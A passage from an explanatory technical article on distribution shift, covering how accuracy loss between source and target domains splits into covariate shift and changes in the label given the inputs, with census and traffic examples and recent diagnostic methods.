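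The same is true of learned features. On FMoW satellite images, Cai and colleagues compared ERM with DANN, a method that uses unlabelled target images to learn features whose distribution looks the same in both domains. They split each network's loss of accuracy into a part due to changes in the distribution of its features and a part due to changes in the relation between those features and the labels. For ERM, the first part was about 7.4 points and the second was zero. For DANN, the figures were 1.7 and 5.3 points. DANN had made the features more alike across domains, but their relation to the labels had become less stable, and its accuracy on the target was no better than ERM's.

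### Changes in Y given X are common in tables

Liu and colleagues applied this decomposition to five datasets from the US census and traffic records. They found 169 pairs of source and target domains for which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87% of these pairs, shift in $Y|X$ accounted for more than half of the drop, though their introduction gives the figure as 80%.

The table shows the seven pairs examined most closely. The last column shows how well accuracy on the source predicts accuracy on the target across many models.

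| Prediction task | Source and target | Drop in accuracy | Share due to $Y\|X$ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Length of taxi ride | New York, Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severity of accident | California, Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
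| Public health insurance | 2010, 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly younger, mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last pair to produce covariate shift. That pair and the one that changes over time are the only two where changes in the inputs account for most of the drop. They are also the two where a model's accuracy on the source best predicts its accuracy on the target.

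They suggest that tables have more $Y|X$ shift because they leave out relevant variables, whereas an image or a sentence usually contains most of what is needed to label it. Their income example supports this. For California and Puerto Rico, the decision tree picked out university-educated people in fields such as business, law and education, so the researchers suspected that language mattered. Adding each person's English proficiency reduced the drop from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but it made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota.

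The 87% does not measure how often the best label changes. It also leaves out pairs with smaller drops, and many of the pairs share a source domain, so they are not independent. The shares also depend on which inputs one uses to compare error rates. In the example with two phrases, $Y|X$ accounts for 15 of the 24 points on the shared distribution, but only 12 on the new customers' inputs.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* reports the same pattern in a larger analysis of 7,650 pairs, with $Y|X$ shifts more prevalent in tables and $X$ shifts more dominant in images. Its three datasets are among Liu and colleagues' five, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

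Liu and colleagues also compared 22 methods, each with 200 configurations per pair. Ordinarily trained ensembles of decision trees were competitive in six of the seven settings, but they lost about as much accuracy between source and target as other models. Methods designed for imbalanced data or fairness did not clearly improve on XGBoost, the tree ensemble they were built on. The ranking of DRO methods varied widely between settings. The DRO methods used neural networks, so comparing them with XGBoost is partly a comparison of neural networks with tree ensembles.

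None of these methods gave the classifier a description of the state or city it was predicting for, so the results do not show how much such metadata would help. They do show that robust training is not a general remedy for changes in $Y|X$.

### Newer diagnostics

Several recent methods look for changes that an average hides. If a change in $Y|X$ raises the error rate by 20 points for a tenth of customers and lowers it by 2 points for the rest, the average rises by only 0.2 points. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) searches for subgroups with a large loss of performance, after an expert has chosen the smallest group and the smallest loss worth finding. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) looks for the features responsible by correcting the source model with as few features as possible to recover the performance lost on the target. On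 partly artificial data, where the responsible features were known, its method identified them much better than earlier methods.

*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) uses networks to tell two domains apart. In a simple version, one network sees only $x$ and another sees both $x$ and $y$. In the original posterior-drift example, Anna and Ben use each phrase equally often, so the best guess of the reviewer from the phrase alone is right 50% of the time. Adding the mark raises this to 62.5%, which shows that they give different marks for the same words.

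In one test, the researchers swapped two easily confused labels in a region containing 22% of a dataset. Monitors that used only the inputs did not detect the change, while the new method detected it at nine standard errors. The method also detected artificial errors in 10% of the labels on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs labelled by many people. It did not detect differences between real groups of annotators, but there may have been differences too small for it to detect.

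In credit scoring, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) first tests whether a change in the mix of borrowers explains a model's decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes whatever remains to a changed relation between inputs and outcome. That remainder can also include errors from the earlier steps, such as poorly estimated weights, so it is weaker evidence of a changed relation than a direct comparison of labels.

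*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) applies the decomposition to language models that stand in for consumers in market research. Reweighting can correct the forecast if the simulated panel has too many young city dwellers, but not if the model overstates how often they would buy the product. In that case, the company has to correct the answers using data from real customers or stop relying on the panel.

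### What cannot be tested without target labels

All of these checks on $Y|X$ need labels from the domains they compare, so they cannot show whether a new domain without labels follows a familiar rule. Unlabelled inputs from the new domain aren't enough either, as Colored MNIST showed. If two new customers write exactly the same reviews but always give opposite marks, a classifier that uses only the reviews makes the same predictions for both, so its error rates for the two customers add up to 100%.

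Labelled source domains can put an upper limit on the share of customers with a reversed rule, as long as new customers come from the same population. If none of 30 randomly chosen customers has a reversed rule, then with 95% confidence, fewer than about 10% of the population do. With only four domains, as in PACS, the same calculation gives a limit of 53%. To judge whether one rule fits a new style of picture, people therefore have to rely mainly on what they know about pictures.

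A few target labels can help a lot if they are well chosen. Liu and colleagues found that adding labelled data for 250 people from the part of the Puerto Rican data with the largest changes improved predictions more than adding labelled data for 250 people chosen at random. In the example with two equal groups of annotators, a new annotator's labels for three disputed sentences would be enough to identify their group correctly 97% of the time. If the three sentences were chosen at random, there would be a 34% chance that none were disputed, and the labels would then give no information about the group.
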